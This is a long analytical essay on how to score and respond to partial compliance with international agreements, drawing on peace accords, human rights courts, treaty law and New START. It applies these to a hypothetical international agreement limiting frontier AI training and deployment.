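So in late 2023 one could truthfully report either that Colombia had carried out a third of the accord or that it was more than halfway to carrying out all of it. The higher figure depends on treating every step on the scale as equally large. That is doubtful, since moving from nothing to "minimal" may take one meeting, while moving from "intermediate" to "complete" may take years of spending. The Keough School of Global Affairs and the institute avoid this problem by reporting the share of stipulations at each level.

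The University of Notre Dame's *Navigating the shift* reports that by November 2025, 36 percent of the Colombian accord's stipulations were complete and nearly 43 percent were still minimally implemented or not started. Only 13 percent of the stipulations on gender and 14 percent of those on ethnic groups were complete. Notre Dame's *Navigating the waters of peace* counts 130 stipulations on gender, and without them the completed share rises to about 43 percent. The 36 percent total would give a Colombian woman who was counting on the gender provisions a much too hopeful impression.

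Each completed stipulation adds the same amount to that percentage, about a sixth of a percentage point, whether it took a single decree or a long programme of land reform. The accord promised three million hectares to farmers with little or no land. Caracol Radio's *Contraloría tras 10 años del Acuerdo Final* (2026) reports that the state had allocated 107,000 hectares, or 3.5 percent of the promised land.

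A provision may also score zero for reasons that have little to do with the provision itself. The Kroc Institute (2019) explained that some commitments had not begun because they depended on others that were still under way. A scorer who gives zero to both the unfinished commitment and the one waiting for it has counted one delay twice. The same would happen to A and B if A's evaluators were late, because A could not withhold models for failing tests that nobody had run.

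Other measures give different totals for the same accord. Caracol Radio gives a total of 57 percent, based on the indicators in the government's implementation plan. It also reports that the comptroller general, Colombia's public auditor, found that the state had spent 65 percent of its financial target but closed only 30 percent of the gap in living conditions and services that the money was meant to close. Infobae's *Acuerdo de Paz* (2026) also cites the comptroller, but gives 37 percent of the money needed over the accord's 15 years. The two outlets presumably use different targets. Spending is also a generous measure. Of 136 national projects reported as investment in peace in 2025, the comptroller found that only 18 were wholly devoted to the accord, and that in 48 others the share for peace was below 10 percent.

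Infobae also compares how many stipulations were completed in 19 months under each of three presidents. The number rose by 106 under Santos, who signed the accord, by 22 under Duque and by 7 under Petro. Later presidents may have tried less hard, or the easier stipulations may have been completed first; we can't tell which from the count alone. Future scores for rural reform will also have one fewer independent source. At the new government's request, the UN mission in Colombia will stop monitoring that part of the accord, according to MercoPress' *El acuerdo de paz de Colombia cumple diez años* (2026).

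### Does a higher total predict lasting peace?

A total score can predict outcomes that people care about. In *Implementing the Peace*, Joshi and Quinn (2015) used data on comprehensive peace agreements signed since 1989 and combined the scores for each agreement's provisions into one overall level of implementation. They found that peace lasted longer where that level was higher, and the effect was statistically significant over the long term. The effect also extended to fighting between the government and armed groups that had never signed the agreement.

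Carrying out reforms may remove some of the original causes of a war, and former enemies may get used to dealing with each other through normal politics. Each side may also get evidence, year after year, that the other means to keep its word. That evidence depends more on the accumulated record than on any one provision, which is a good argument for looking at the total.

Narrower scores also predict peace. *Annualized Implementation Data on Comprehensive Intrastate Peace Accords, 1989–2012* combined just eight provisions into a score for reform of the army, police and other security forces, and found that higher scores went with less conflict in the long run, again including conflict with groups that had not signed. Mac Ginty, Joshi and Lee (2019), in *Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace*, found the same for the liberal provisions of 34 accords. The security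 reform score alone might therefore predict peace almost as well as the total. The studies show that implementation matters, but they leave open whether the whole matters more than a few well-chosen parts.

Mac Ginty and colleagues also found that UN peacekeepers made peace last longer, while verification mechanisms did not. Another study by the same three researchers, summarised by E-International Relations, found that temporary power-sharing, procedures for settling disputes, and verification together raised implementation by more than 47 percent. The results are compatible if verification helps mainly by getting the parties to carry out the other provisions. It would then be an enabling provision, and a scorer who gave it separate marks would count its benefit twice.

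Quinn and Sharif (2022), in *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories*, report that three out of four comprehensive agreements kept the peace between those who signed. If that share holds for the 34 accords in the matrix, there were only eight or nine returns to war to learn from. Researchers also can't assign implementation at random. Parties that want peace are more likely to carry out reforms and less likely to resume fighting, so part of the link between implementation and peace may reflect their intentions. War also stops reform, so low implementation can be a result of renewed fighting. Quinn and Sharif found that in conflicts over control of the central government, fighting most often resumed in the first year, when there had been little time to implement anything.

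Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that many peace provisions are tasks a government can finish, such as passing an electoral law. A finished task usually stays finished, so marks tend to rise over time and their average reflects accumulated progress. A compute cap is a restraint that A has to observe every day. A could keep the cap for nine years and then destroy most of its value with one secret run in the tenth, yet A's average mark over the decade would be 0.9.

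Researchers on civil wars can also test their scores against whether fighting has resumed. Scorers of an AI agreement that aims to prevent a catastrophe have no such test unless the catastrophe happens. They could use more immediate outcomes, such as how many models that failed their tests reached the public, or how quickly the largest training runs grew. But A and B would first have to agree on which of these outcomes the agreement was meant to change.

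## What does partial compliance reveal about a party?

A low score shows that a party missed something, but not why. Suppose A and B also agree to declare all their large data centres by 1 March. B declares 18, but A's satellites have found 20. A phone call may solve the problem if B's officials misread the text, but if B is hiding a training run, A may have only weeks to respond.

### Six explanations for the same gap

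| Explanation | What happened in B | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | The two sites do AI work only part of the time, and B thinks the duty covers only full-time AI sites | B adopted this reading before anyone complained, and accepts it when A relies on it too |
| Lack of capacity | B has no register of privately owned chips and too few officials to compile one | B also left out sites it had no reason to hide, and its list improves when A sends help |
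| Delay | The law requiring owners to report takes effect in June | B has kept to the earlier steps of a published timetable |
| Domestic obstruction | A cloud company sued, and a court suspended the reporting rule | The government is defending the rule in court |
| Bargaining move | B is withholding the two sites until A sells it more chips | B admits it, names its price and could supply the data at once |
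| Deliberate evasion | B is using the sites for a run above the cap | B disguised the sites' owners or power supply, and changes its story as evidence comes in |

A party that misses a provision as a bargaining move has to do so openly, because the other side can't respond to a demand it hasn't heard. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how Russia halted inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason, but Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems. Iran also openly reduced its compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal after the United States withdrew.

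A party evades an agreement most successfully when nobody notices a gap in its compliance. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it belonged to the convention that banned them. The convention had no inspections, and the programme came to light only through defectors. Until then, the Soviet Union's record looked better than that of a state that openly admitted missing a deadline.

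The explanations can also overlap, because a government may use a real ambiguity to test what it can get away with. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives an example from the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited American and Soviet missile defences. The treaty required early-warning radars to be "along the periphery" of the country and face outward. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to build the next one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

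### Management or enforcement

Chayes and Chayes believe that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They don't claim to have measured this, and they doubt that anyone could. For instance, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They instead assume that states tend to comply, partly because governments help to write the treaties they sign and partly because following an existing rule takes less effort than reconsidering it every time.

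Some scholars trace most failures to comply to unclear treaty language, limited capacity and the time that large changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half the members had fully reported their use of ozone-destroying chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the figures without help. Capable governments can fail too. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany despite both countries' export controls. An AI agreement would have the same weakness because it too would depend on private companies.

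On this view, a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance, which may be well short of perfect. Similarly, drivers on American highways may average ten miles an hour over the limit without much concern from the police. Chayes and Chayes expect parties to tolerate less noncompliance when they rely heavily on each other's performance, as in arms control, but note that even there parties overlook a good deal of it.

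Their remedy is to ask the party for its reasons and deal with them one by one. The Soviet government said the Krasnoyarsk radar tracked objects in space. American officials challenged this for years and tied the issue to progress on new arms agreements, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The ABM Treaty stayed in force throughout. A could likewise respond to B's two missing sites by clarifying the definition, offering engineers and agreeing a new date. If B still declared nothing, its innocent explanations would be much harder to believe. The European Commission was similarly patient when it promised to treat new signatories of its AI code as acting in good faith.

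But A may not have years, since a site with 100,000 advanced chips could reach the cap in about a month. Waiting would therefore be much safer if B agreed to switch off the chips at the two sites while the governments talked.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but argue that governments may be choosing treaties they'll have no trouble keeping. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her own orchestras switched to easier music.

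Downs and colleagues call a treaty's difficulty its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They show how depth relates to enforcement with a model of two states that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each is tempted to cheat, and the temptation grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper. The threat of a trade war lasting two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat never to cooperate again can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the pattern is plausible for any agreement in which each side would like to cheat while the other complies.

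Their historical evidence mostly fits their argument. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so it was not very hard to comply with. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded much more, and its parties cheated more. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, which is hard to explain by a lack of capacity. The START agreement on nuclear arms is harder for their argument to explain, because it cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent with no real provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union then collapsed, so nobody knows how much of the cut would have happened anyway.

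Both sides cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers. For more than twenty years, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and captains often ignored the limit because nobody could measure what they discharged. In 1978, governments began to require new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water to keep it from mixing with oil. Almost all owners complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that port authorities could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues add that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Ports probably needed to be able to both detect violations and penalise them to have much influence on owners.

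The disagreement matters less for provisions that require little of anyone. A cap of 10^26 FLOP changes nothing for a state whose largest planned run is 10^25 FLOP, but it constrains one that had planned a run of 5 × 10^26. If both comply fully, only the second has given up anything. A state may also find the cap easy to keep in its first year and hard to keep in its third, so a good early record is weak evidence about how it will behave later.

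### Did the treaty change anyone's behaviour?

Even if parties to a treaty behave better than outsiders, the treaty may not be the cause, because states that already intend to behave well are more likely to join. Researchers call this selection. Von Stein (2005) examined it in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. Simmons had earlier treated this promise as a real constraint on governments. Once von Stein accounted for the conditions that led states to accept the article, she found that the legal commitment had little power to constrain them. On her account, the treaty mainly screened states, separating those ready to comply from those that weren't.

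*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to von Stein, argues that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A state may join because it already intends to comply, and the commitment may then stop it from changing its mind. The reply also argues that von Stein's statistical method rests on strong assumptions, and that selection explains little of the difference between her results and those of Simmons. So the empirical question remained open, but the reply seems right that evidence of screening does not rule out constraint.

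The distinction affects what A can expect when circumstances change. If the agreement only screens, B's signature is good evidence of what B wanted when it signed, but B may stop complying as soon as a larger training run becomes attractive. If the agreement also constrains, B should keep up some of its compliance even then. A can learn which is true only by watching whether B complies with provisions it would now rather not keep.

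### How much should one missed provision count?

A can use Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much the missing declaration should change its opinion of B. Here, a party is "committed" if it intends to keep the agreement even when it would gain by cheating. A starts out 70 percent confident that B is committed, as if there were 100 states that all look like B at this point, of which 70 are committed and 30 are not.

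1. B keeps the evaluation duty. The duty is cheap, so suppose committed and uncommitted states both keep it 90 percent of the time. That means 63 committed and 27 uncommitted states keep it. B is one of these 90 states, and 63 out of 90 is still 70 percent, so A has learned nothing about B's commitment.
2. B misses the data-centre declaration. Suppose committed states miss it 20 percent of the time, because of muddle or delay, and uncommitted states miss it 80 percent of the time. Of the original 100, 14 committed and 24 uncommitted states miss it.
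3. B is now one of those 38 states, and 14 of the 38 are committed. A's confidence falls to about 37 percent.

The first step left the odds unchanged, so A can carry out the others as if it had never seen the evaluation results. As a formula:

P(committed, given a miss) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

If B had declared everything on time, A's confidence that B is committed would have risen to 90 percent, because 56 committed states but only 6 uncommitted ones would have done the same. If B fulfilled nine easy duties and missed only the declaration, an observer who counted provisions would report 90 percent compliance, but A should still put the chance that B is committed at 37 percent.

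A provision is informative if committed and uncommitted parties keep it at different rates. Demanding provisions are usually informative, because only a committed party has much reason to accept the burden. Easy provisions are usually kept at similar rates by both, but missing one may reveal more than missing a demanding one. Suppose committed states miss the evaluation duty 1 percent of the time and uncommitted states 10 percent. Keeping it would raise A's confidence only from 70 to 72 percent, but missing it would lower it to 19 percent, because a committed state has hardly any excuse for missing it.

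The results for the declaration also depend on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Changed assumption | Confidence after a miss | Confidence after a full declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 90% |
| A starts at 90 percent | 69% | 97% |
| A starts at 50 percent | 20% | 80% |
| Committed states miss it half the time | 59% | 85% |
| Uncommitted states seem to miss it only 30 percent of the time | 61% | 73% |

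Committed states might miss the declaration half the time if the deadline was unrealistic or the text unclear. A miss is then weaker evidence about B, which is a good reason to draft clear duties and help parties carry them out. The last row could apply if uncommitted states file false lists that A can't check. A full declaration is then weak evidence of good faith, and better verification would make it stronger.

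A second missed declaration would lower A's confidence from 37 to about 13 percent, but only if the two misses were independent. If B missed both because it still had no register of chips, the second is little further evidence. Dividing states into committed and uncommitted is also crude, since B's science ministry may want the agreement to work while its army wants secret computing power. And A may reasonably act on a small suspicion if a secret run would do great harm, so it can't choose the right response from the percentage alone.

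### What states do when a court gives several orders

Human rights courts offer evidence of how states treat easy and hard obligations. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights usually gives a losing state several specific orders and follows up on each. It might tell a government to compensate a victim's family, apologise in public, prosecute the killers and reform the police. Hawkins and Jacoby (2010), in *A comparison of the European and Inter-American Courts of Human Rights*, studied the 81 cases for which they had compliance reports. States had complied partially in 83 percent, fully in 6 percent and not at all in 11 percent.

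States were more likely to pay money than to take other action, and the broader the action, the less likely they were to do anything. E-International Relations reports that they are also much more willing to make symbolic gestures than to prevent further abuses or hold the perpetrators accountable. The neglected orders could do the most to protect people's rights. A government that has paid and apologised may have carried out half the orders in a judgment without restraining the police force responsible for the killings.

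Compliance falls as the orders demand more, which looks like support for Downs and colleagues, but the harder orders also require more people to cooperate. A finance ministry can pay compensation, while a prosecution needs police, prosecutors and judges whom the government may not control. In *Courts Resisting Courts*, Huneeus breaks compliance down by which part of the state has to act and discusses judges and prosecutors who disobey. So when a killer goes unpunished, the government may be protecting someone, or its own courts may have refused to reopen the case. B's government could face the same difficulty if it could publish evaluation results itself but needed its legislature to enforce a cap on private companies.

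The European Court of Human Rights identifies a violation and leaves the state to choose a remedy, under the supervision of a committee of government representatives. In the period Hawkins and Jacoby studied, states fully complied with nearly 700 judgments a year, but the court issued about twice that many. By the end of 2009, more than 8,000 cases were still open, over 40 percent of them for more than two years. Hawkins and Jacoby examined the 90 leading cases still open in four countries and found partial compliance in 85. This suggests that when a case stays open, the state has usually taken some step toward compliance. It doesn't show that states only partly comply with most of the court's judgments, because a case leaves the list once the state has fully complied.

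Hawkins and Jacoby found that states often stopped at partial compliance, even after repeated pressure, though many researchers had treated it as a stage on the way to full compliance. Some states carried out only part of what a court ordered, and others moved so slowly that it was unclear whether they would ever finish. Some faced such complicated demands that it was hard to tell whether they had complied. States also substituted a response of their own, as B would do if it promised to admit outside evaluators and then had a government laboratory test its models instead. Hawkins and Jacoby also found some evidence that the Inter-American Court got more compliance when it followed up carefully, which modestly supports the managerial approach.

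### Before calling a record "mostly compliant"

Suppose B has kept nine provisions out of ten. An assessor should be able to answer these questions before describing its record as mostly compliant:

1. What would B have done without the agreement? If it had no plans for a run above the cap, keeping the cap shows little.
2. Which provision did B miss, and which others rely on it? Two undeclared data centres also cast doubt on B's compliance with the cap and on whether it has submitted every model for testing.
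3. Who confirmed that B kept the other nine? B's own reports are weaker evidence than inspections, especially for provisions it would gain from breaking.
4. Did B do what the text required, or something else that it preferred?
5. What reason did B give, and what happened when A dealt with it? If A sent engineers and B turned them away at the gate, lack of capacity is no longer a convincing excuse.
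6. Is the gap closing? The assessor needs at least two dates to tell a delay from a settled habit.
7. If B has missed several provisions, do the misses have a common cause? Five late reports from one understaffed office may be less worrying than two unrelated failures.
8. What could B gain from the gap before A could respond? For two large undeclared data centres, the answer might be a training run above the cap.

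## What may others do when only one part is broken?

If B concludes that A broke one provision on purpose, B may want to drop some of its own promises. If the agreement has no rules on breach, B's options depend on two bodies of law. The law of treaties governs when a state may end or suspend a treaty. The law of state responsibility sometimes permits a state to respond to a wrong with limited measures that would otherwise be unlawful.

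### Dropping a single provision

Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties can use a treaty's right to withdraw or suspend only on the entire treaty, unless the text or the parties' agreement provides otherwise. A right to leave on six months' notice would therefore not let B withdraw from the cap and keep the evaluations. The same default applies to most other grounds for getting out of a treaty, such as a mistake about an important fact or a fundamental change of circumstances.

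There is an exception for a ground that relates solely to particular clauses. B may invoke it against those clauses, and must leave the rest in force, if three conditions hold:

1. the parties can apply the rest of the treaty without those clauses;
2. the clauses were not an essential basis of the other parties' consent to the treaty as a whole;
3. it would not be unjust to continue performing the rest.

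Suppose an unforeseen change affects only one of the provisions in the agreement between A and B, and B invokes it.

| Provision B wants to drop | Can the parties apply the rest? | Was it essential to A's consent? | Is it fair to continue the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Yes | Yes, if A joined mainly to slow development | Probably, if both are free of the cap |
| Evaluation provision | No, because the deployment limit needs the results | Probably | Doubtful, since each side would have to trust the other about failed models |
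| Deployment limit | Yes | Yes, if A joined mainly to keep dangerous models off the market | Probably, since both would still receive test results |

The evaluation provision fails the first condition, so B could invoke the change only against the whole agreement or not at all. The cap and the deployment limit meet that condition, so whether B could invoke the change against either one alone depends on why A signed. A and B could prevent a dispute over A's reasons by listing the essential provisions in the text.

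### Material breach

Article 60 covers breach separately and does not repeat those conditions. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. A breach is material if it is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. B doesn't have to suspend the same provision that A broke, so it could respond to a forbidden training run by withholding test results.

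An essential provision need not express the treaty's main aim. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention, avoided the word "fundamental" because an ancillary provision may have persuaded a state to join. A duty to admit inspectors could easily qualify. The definition concerns the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation, and lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is enough.

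A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in A would almost certainly be a material breach of the cap, but lawyers would disagree about a run of 1.01 × 10^26. If A barred outside evaluators, B could call that material too, because nobody could then apply the deployment limit. A test report that arrived a week late would hardly qualify. Releasing a model that failed its tests is a material breach if the agreement exists to keep dangerous models off the market, but if it exists mainly to slow development, A could reasonably argue that the breach was not material.

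B's position is more complicated if state C has also joined. After a material breach by A, Article 60 offers these options:

- B and C can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and A or among all three.
- If the breach specially affects B, B can suspend all or part of the treaty between itself and A.
- If the breach radically changes every party's position with respect to further performance, B can suspend all or part of the treaty for itself, towards everyone.

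B can stop sending test results to A and keep sending them to C, so suspension towards A alone suits the evaluation provision. It doesn't suit the cap, because B can't train a model that exceeds the cap only towards A. The rule on radical change exists for such cases, and its drafters had disarmament treaties in mind. But if B used it to suspend the cap entirely, C, which has broken nothing, would face two rivals without a cap and would probably suspend its own, so a single breach could lawfully end the cap in all three states.

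The rule on radical change fits the other provisions less well. If A hides its test results, B still has good reason to exchange results with C. If A releases a failed model, the danger may reach everyone, but B's restraint is still useful because a second dangerous model would add to the harm.

Under Article 65, B must also tell the other parties what it intends to do and why, then normally wait at least three months for objections. If A objects, the parties must look for a peaceful settlement. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete three runs at the cap in those three months, so B would probably rely on an exception for "special urgency".

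Waiting too long is also risky. Under Article 45, B can lose the right to invoke a breach if it learns the facts and then acts as though it accepts that the treaty continues. A government that takes the patient approach of Chayes and Chayes should therefore reserve its rights in writing.

While a treaty is suspended, Article 72 forbids the parties to obstruct its resumption. If B stops sharing test results, it can easily start again. But if B suspends the cap and trains a model at five times the limit, the model will still exist when the cap resumes. A could plausibly claim that training it was obstruction.

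### Countermeasures and the Danube dams

If the breach isn't material, or B wants to keep the treaty running, it can consider a countermeasure. This is a normally unlawful act by which an injured state tries to make the wrongdoer comply again. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997) sets out the conditions:

1. The countermeasure responds to an earlier wrongful act and targets the state that committed it.
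2. The injured state has already called on the other to stop or make amends.
3. The effects are commensurate with the injury, taking account of the rights in question.
4. The purpose is to induce compliance, so the measure must be reversible.

The case began with a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build locks and power plants on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. The treaty called them "a single and indivisible operational system of works". In 1989, after intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended its work and then abandoned Nagymaros. Czechoslovakia, which had almost finished Gabčíkovo, could have ended the treaty because of Hungary's breach, but this would not have completed the project.

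Czechoslovakia instead started building a replacement scheme on its own territory in November 1991. On 19 May 1992, Hungary announced that it would terminate the treaty six days later. In October, Czechoslovakia diverted between 80 and 90 percent of the river's water through the new scheme before returning it to the main channel.

The Court ruled against both states. Hungary had no right to abandon its works. Czechoslovakia had responded to a real wrong and had repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work, but the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of a fair share of the river. Hungary had once agreed to a diversion, but only as part of a scheme that both states would run and benefit from.

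The Court also rejected Hungary's termination, by eleven votes to four. When Hungary terminated the treaty in May 1992, Czechoslovakia was still building, which the Court did not consider a breach. Czechoslovakia breached the treaty with the diversion five months later, and Hungary had helped to cause that breach by breaking the treaty first. The Court also held that the two states' breaches did not end the treaty, since both had carried out much of it at great cost.

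So the word "indivisible" did not give either state a right to abandon everything when one part failed. The Court ordered them to negotiate, and accepted that building Nagymaros no longer had any point because both states had given up the method of operation that required it. If A and B want the whole agreement to end when one provision fails, they should say so directly, because calling the provisions a package may not be enough.

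The ruling on Hungary's timing would also matter to B. Suppose A builds a data centre with a million H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days. If the agreement restricts only training runs, B can't treat the construction as a breach. To respond earlier, B would need a provision that covers preparations, such as a duty to declare large sites before the chips arrive.

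Proportionality leaves B some choice. If A withholds the results for one of its five models, B could withhold comparable results until A sends them. A training run above the cap would be much harder to justify, because it would cause a different and probably larger harm and would be hard to undo. The Court also treated breaches of other agreements differently. If A broke a trade treaty, B might be able to take countermeasures, but it could not terminate the AI agreement because of that breach.

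### When one state's duty depends on another's

B might prefer the simpler argument that it promised to share test results because A did, so it owes nothing while A withholds its own. Greece tried a similar argument against the country now called North Macedonia.

In a 1995 accord, Greece promised not to object if its neighbour applied to join international organisations that Greece belonged to. It could object only if the organisation would call the applicant something other than its provisional UN name, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". At a 2008 NATO summit, Greece objected because the two governments had not settled their dispute over the name. The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011) found that the objection broke the accord.

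Greece also argued that, even if its objection was a breach, its neighbour's conduct excused it. The International Court of Justice's *5 December 2011 Judgment* (2011) gives the fullest account of this argument. Greece claimed that its duty was reciprocal to its neighbour's duties under the accord, which included negotiating over the name and no longer using a symbol from the neighbour's old flag. It therefore believed it could withhold its own performance if its neighbour didn't fulfil those duties. Greece also relied on partial suspension under Article 60 and on countermeasures, but it considered the reciprocity argument easier to use because it required no advance notice.

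By Greece's own account, all these arguments required it to prove that its neighbour had broken the accord and that Greece had objected in response. The Court considered six alleged breaches and found only one, the neighbour's army's use of the banned symbol. That use had stopped in 2004, and Greece could not show that its objection four years later was a response to it. Judge Simma (2011), in *Application of Interim Accord*, agreed that all of Greece's defences failed but disagreed with how the Court evaluated the reciprocity argument. The Court did not decide whether international law recognises a reciprocity defence outside the rules on breach and countermeasures.

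B would therefore take a risk by relying on an unwritten link between its duty and A's. The Court noted that some provisions of the accord bound only one side, and that an exception to Greece's duty did not create a duty for its neighbour. Two promises in the same document are not automatically conditional on each other, but A and B could make them so by adding one sentence to their agreement.

### New START

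New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, shows what can happen when a state drops verification but promises to keep the limits. The treaty entered into force in February 2011 and gave each country until February 2018 to meet limits of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each country could conduct up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved or changed status.

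Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia refused, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions put its own inspectors at a disadvantage. In January 2023, the US State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to meet in the commission that handled disputes.

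President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. The foreign ministry said Russia would keep to the numerical limits until the treaty expired and would still notify the United States of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In effect, Russia treated the limits as separable from the means of checking them.

The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid and insisted that Russia was still bound by every provision. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. Russia could have relied on general treaty law if it had shown a material breach, and it did accuse the United States of wrongly removing converted launchers and bombers from the count. But Putin's main complaint was about Western support for Ukraine. Even if that support had been unlawful, it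 would not have been a breach of New START. The International Court of Justice had held in the Danube case that a state can terminate a treaty for breach only if that treaty itself was breached, and Article 60 applies the same test to suspension.

The Biden administration chose countermeasures. It withheld the data update due in March 2023. From 1 June it also withheld most notifications about missiles and launchers, stopped sharing technical data from missile tests, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. American officials said they would reverse these measures if Russia returned to compliance, and the United States kept to the limits.

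These measures fit the conditions in the Danube case well. They responded to an earlier refusal, affected similar rights, and were easy to undo. The administration even published its own totals that May, including 1,419 deployed warheads. But the countermeasures didn't bring back inspections, and they left each government with less information about the other.

The State Department could be confident that Russia was breaking the verification provisions, because American inspectors were not getting in. Compliance with the warhead limit was harder to judge. Russia had last declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, in September 2022. In its report on 2024, the department could not determine whether Russia had complied throughout the year. It judged that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly for part of it. It did not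 believe Russia had engaged in large-scale activity above the limits.

Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries, which inspectors used to check. An AI agreement would have the same problem, since satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. The uncertainty would also be more dangerous, because a single forbidden training run might produce the model that the agreement was supposed to prevent, while a few extra warheads make little difference to countries that already have more than a thousand.

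The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but this would not have restored inspections. For nearly three years after the suspension, the American government had found no large breach of the numerical limits. This is some evidence that parties can keep to limits for a while without verification, although it is hard to know how many more weapons either side would have deployed if there had been no limits.

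### Responses in MIRI's draft

Negotiators can also write their own rules on breach. In the draft published by If Anyone Builds It, a state that suspects a violation must notify the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If the dispute continues, an Executive Council of 15 states can order a challenge inspection by majority vote, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats on the Executive Council, but none has a veto.

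If the council finds a violation, it can require additional monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities, require it to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. These responses can be partial. For example, the council could respond to one undeclared cluster by placing more inspectors at that site while every other provision stayed in force. Scher and colleagues similarly expect enforcement to start with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans.

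The council can also recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. But a single state can take them without the council's approval if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the articles on training, chips or research. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the state must first try other measures such as sanctions. The council reviews each action and can respond if a state has misused the power.

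The draft does not list refusing to admit inspectors among the violations that justify protective action, but other states would probably treat a refusal as evidence of a listed violation. Exceeding the training thresholds without permission is on the list, and the draft presumes that anyone who does so is trying to build superintelligence. A run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, only 10 percent over the limit, could therefore lead to protective action. The main safeguard would be the requirement that the action be proportionate, which each state would at first interpret for itself.

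The draft does not give parties any right to relax their own limits because another state has exceeded its limits. This fits the draft's purpose, since a second forbidden project would increase the danger. A state that suspended its cap in response could itself become a target for protective action. But the draft doesn't expressly exclude suspension under Article 60, which only specific treaty provisions on breach can override. It would need such an exclusion to rule this response out.

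Protective actions also go well beyond ordinary countermeasures, which cannot lawfully involve force. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many states would deny that training a model is one. Only the treaty's members promise not to treat measured protective actions as aggression.

A state also cannot leave only part of the treaty. Under the withdrawal article from If Anyone Builds It, a state must decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests and give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states may still take protective action against it afterwards, so it would gain very little freedom by leaving.

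In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal for an agreement with a compute cap. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members could leave before the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers analysed.

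That notice period would still be too long if a member were conducting a secret run, which might take only a month. B would need a way to respond while still in the agreement.

Finke also suggests that an outsider's progress might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which could justify leaving even without a withdrawal clause. The Danube case makes this doubtful. The International Court of Justice held that the change must be unforeseen and must radically transform what the parties still have to do. It rejected Hungary's argument that political upheaval and falling profits met this test. Parties to a compute cap would almost certainly foresee that outsiders might catch up.

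### Fines for companies

Regulators can respond to a partial breach more easily than B can. If B suspends its own cap in response, it gives up some of the restraint that the agreement was supposed to secure. A regulator can fine a company while leaving the company's other duties, and those of its competitors, in force.

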